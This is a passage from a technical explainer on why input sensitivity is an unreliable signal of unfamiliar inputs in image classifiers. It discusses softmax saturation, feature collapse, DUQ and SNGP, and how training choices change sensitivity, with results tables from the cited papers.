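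mⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ

If no two rows of V are identical, which is a very weak condition, for almost every x all these margins grow without limit and the confidence tends to 1.

The gradient of this margin with respect to the input is vₖ − vⱼ, which is constant throughout the last region. The gradient of the softmax score at T = 1, derived earlier, therefore becomes

∇S = S Σⱼ pⱼ (vₖ − vⱼ)

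Each rival's probability pⱼ is less than exp(−mⱼ), so this gradient shrinks towards zero exponentially as α grows.

Suppose a ten-class network has equal margins over all nine rivals, and a small step raises each margin by 0.1 anywhere in the last region. The softmax score then rises by 0.025 where the margins are 2, by 0.00004 where they are 10, and by 0.000000002 where they are 20. The most distant input, with margins of 20, looks about 14 million times less sensitive than the nearest, with margins of 2.

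Measuring the margins instead of the probabilities removes the saturation, but the margin gradient still doesn't measure distance, because it is exactly the same at an input a thousand times farther along the ray. The theorem also doesn't establish whether that gradient is larger or smaller than the gradients at familiar images. A high temperature T only delays the saturation until the margins are large compared with T.

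Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested it by scaling up images of uniform noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% of the images given to the MNIST network and 99.9% of those given to the CIFAR-10 network. Confidence can therefore be close to its maximum on noise of this kind even when the pixel values are valid.

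Sensitivity can be low far from the training data even when confidence is low. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training point xₗ. Far from all the training points, these terms and their slopes vanish, so the classes become equally likely and the logits barely change with the input. A very unfamiliar input is therefore insensitive in an RBF network too, but with almost no confidence instead of almost total confidence.

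### Feature collapse

An unfamiliar input can also look insensitive because the network ignores whatever makes it unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature collapse" for the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones.

They give an example with two input values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is far outside the data, but the classifier gives it the same output as (1, 0). The output doesn't respond to x₂ at either point and responds equally to x₁ at both, so no measurement of sensitivity can distinguish the two inputs.

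It isn't obvious that the classifier should separate them. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, an extreme x₂ matters if it is a medical measurement but not if it is the temperature of a distant planet. The labels don't indicate which kind of quantity x₂ is.

Ordinary training does little to make networks keep such information. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that classifiers can discard much of their input because relying on spurious correlations may improve performance on the training distribution. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the training objective directly encourages collapse in networks that end in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points. The Gaussian process then assigns high confidence to collapsed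 inputs because their features resemble those of the training data.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check for collapse. The check estimates how densely familiar features are packed around each image's features, then plots this density for familiar and unfamiliar images. A collapsed image has the same features as some familiar image, and therefore the same density, so if the two plots don't overlap, none of the tested images has collapsed. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because different features can have the same density.

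Two inputs with identical features get identical scores but can differ in sensitivity. Suppose a feature h equals x up to x = 1 and 6 − 5x beyond it. At x = 0.5 and x = 1.1 the feature is 0.5, so any score computed from h is the same at both points. But a step of 0.01 in the direction that increases h raises it to 0.51 at the first point and to 0.55 at the second. A perturbation could therefore separate some collapsed inputs that the score alone can't, though not inputs that differ only in a value the network ignores, as in the example of van Amersfoort and colleagues.

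### Keeping features sensitive to distance

A limit on steepness is not enough to prevent collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a network's smoothness (the continuity of its map from inputs to features) from its sensitivity (how the features respond to perturbations). A constant function is perfectly smooth but maps all inputs to the same features.

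van Amersfoort and colleagues designed DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) to keep features sensitive. DUQ learns a centre e_c for each class c, and replaces the softmax with

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of e_c and σ sets the distance scale. The class with the largest K_c is the prediction, and a low maximum means that the image is far from every centre. During training, DUQ adds the penalty

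λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

which penalises gradients for being too small as well as too large. In a two-dimensional test, a penalty only on large gradients left the network confident in places far from the data.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, the two-sided penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. An ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 90.6%. The effect was much smaller with clothing images as the training set and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar set. There, the best setting raised AUROC only from 94.8% to 95.5%, and stronger penalties lowered it.

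The researchers call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty constrains the length of one gradient at each training image and has no effect in directions at right angles to that gradient, so collapse should still be mathematically possible.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which has a clearer guarantee. Its output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, so uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. The hidden layers must then preserve distances between inputs:

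L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower limit rules out collapse. SNGP obtains this limit in residual networks, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If the change in g is at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, the correction can't cancel the difference between two inputs. With B blocks, the limits are L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ. SNGP limits α by spectral normalisation, which shrinks any weight matrix that stretches vectors by more than a set amount.

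This guarantee is weak in deep networks. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so distances can shrink a thousandfold. Users can also loosen the limit on how much each matrix stretches vectors. Liu and colleagues made this limit adjustable because other parts of a network, such as batch normalisation, can rescale the corrections. In *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) let each matrix stretch vectors by up to a factor of 6, which no longer ensures that α is below 1.

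The experiments give better support than the guarantee. Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with each of SNGP's two changes separately and with both. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which higher is better:

| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
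| Ordinary | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| SNGP | 99.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% |
| DUQ | 97.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 78.0% |

On CIFAR-100, neither change helped alone, but the two together did, as we would expect if a distance-based output layer needs features that preserve distance.

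DUQ has proved harder to scale. Liu and colleagues object that its gradient penalty can push the corrections in a residual network towards zero, so that some blocks do nothing. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation.

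SNGP is still a serious method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one network, though SNGP doesn't capture disagreement between very different networks that fit the data equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that SNGP was less overconfident than an ordinary network on unfamiliar medical images. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on numerical prediction tasks where the correct uncertainty is known, and a version of SNGP was one of the two that came closest to it. But ensembles are also strong. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, they clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting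 very unfamiliar images on ImageNet.

The success of these methods doesn't support reading sensitivity as unfamiliarity, because both measure unfamiliarity by distance in feature space. If SNGP preserved distances perfectly, with L₁ = L₂ = 1, every small perturbation would move the features by its own length. Features would then be equally sensitive for all inputs, so feature sensitivity wouldn't indicate which inputs were unfamiliar.

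### Training choices that change sensitivity

Two networks can classify the same images equally well but differ in how sensitive they are to changes in those images. In the MNIST experiments of Hoffman and colleagues, the Jacobian norm was 32.9 without regularisation, 21.5 with dropout (which randomly switches units off during training) and 1.1 with Jacobian regularisation, while accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.0%. If a norm above 10 counted as a sign of unfamiliarity, a typical test digit would be unfamiliar to the first two networks but not to the third, although all three had trained on the same digits.

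Comparing each image with familiar images in the same network removes this difference in overall scale, but training can also change how much groups of images differ in sensitivity. In the MNIST networks that Jakubovitz and Giryes studied, adversarial training removed nearly all the gap in Jacobian norm between original and perturbed digits.

Training can change the response to confidence-raising perturbations even more. Hein and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and two with additional noise images, on which they penalised confidence in any class. For one of these two, they first searched within 0.3 of each noise image for the point where confidence was highest, and penalised it there. They then tested all three networks on noise, before and after a 200-step search for higher confidence within the same distance:

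| Training | Test error | Confidence on noise | After the search | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.87% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 17.5 points |
| Penalty at the noise images | 8.87% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 88.5 points |
| Penalty at the worst nearby points | 8.44% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 1.2 points |

Noise looks extremely sensitive in the second network and almost completely insensitive in the third. The normal network's rise is modest only because its confidence started at 82.5% and could rise only to 100%. The other two networks had trained on noise, so it was arguably no longer unfamiliar to them. The MNIST comparison avoids this problem because all of its networks used the same training images.

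### What a sensitivity claim must specify

"Unfamiliar inputs are more sensitive" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the network and specifies:

- **Output:** The softmax score, its logarithm, the log-odds, a margin and a feature vector can all order the same two images differently.
- **Temperature:** It determines how much saturation hides a change in margin, and how much each rival class counts.
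- **Direction:** Random noise, a step that raises confidence and a step that lowers it test different things. For a gradient step, the claim should also name the score that supplied the gradient.
- **Step size:** A slope describes only very small steps. The search by Hein and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, over 200 times ODIN's usual step of 0.0014, so its results tell us little about ODIN.
- **Starting score:** Without equal starting scores, a rescaling can reverse the result, and a ceiling can hide a difference.
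- **Comparison data:** The claim should say which familiar and unfamiliar images it compares and how they were prepared, since handwritten digits and house numbers can fall on opposite sides of the same familiar images.

In a particular DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, a sign step of 0.0014 can raise an image's log softmax score at T = 1000. An experiment could refute the claim that this step raises the score more for CIFAR-10 test images than for resized LSUN photographs with the same starting score.

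A claim about one image needs the same details. Suppose its log score rises less than those of 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images that started from the same score. The image is then unusual compared with familiar images, but this is evidence of unfamiliarity only if responses this small are more common among the unfamiliar images likely to occur in use than among familiar ones.
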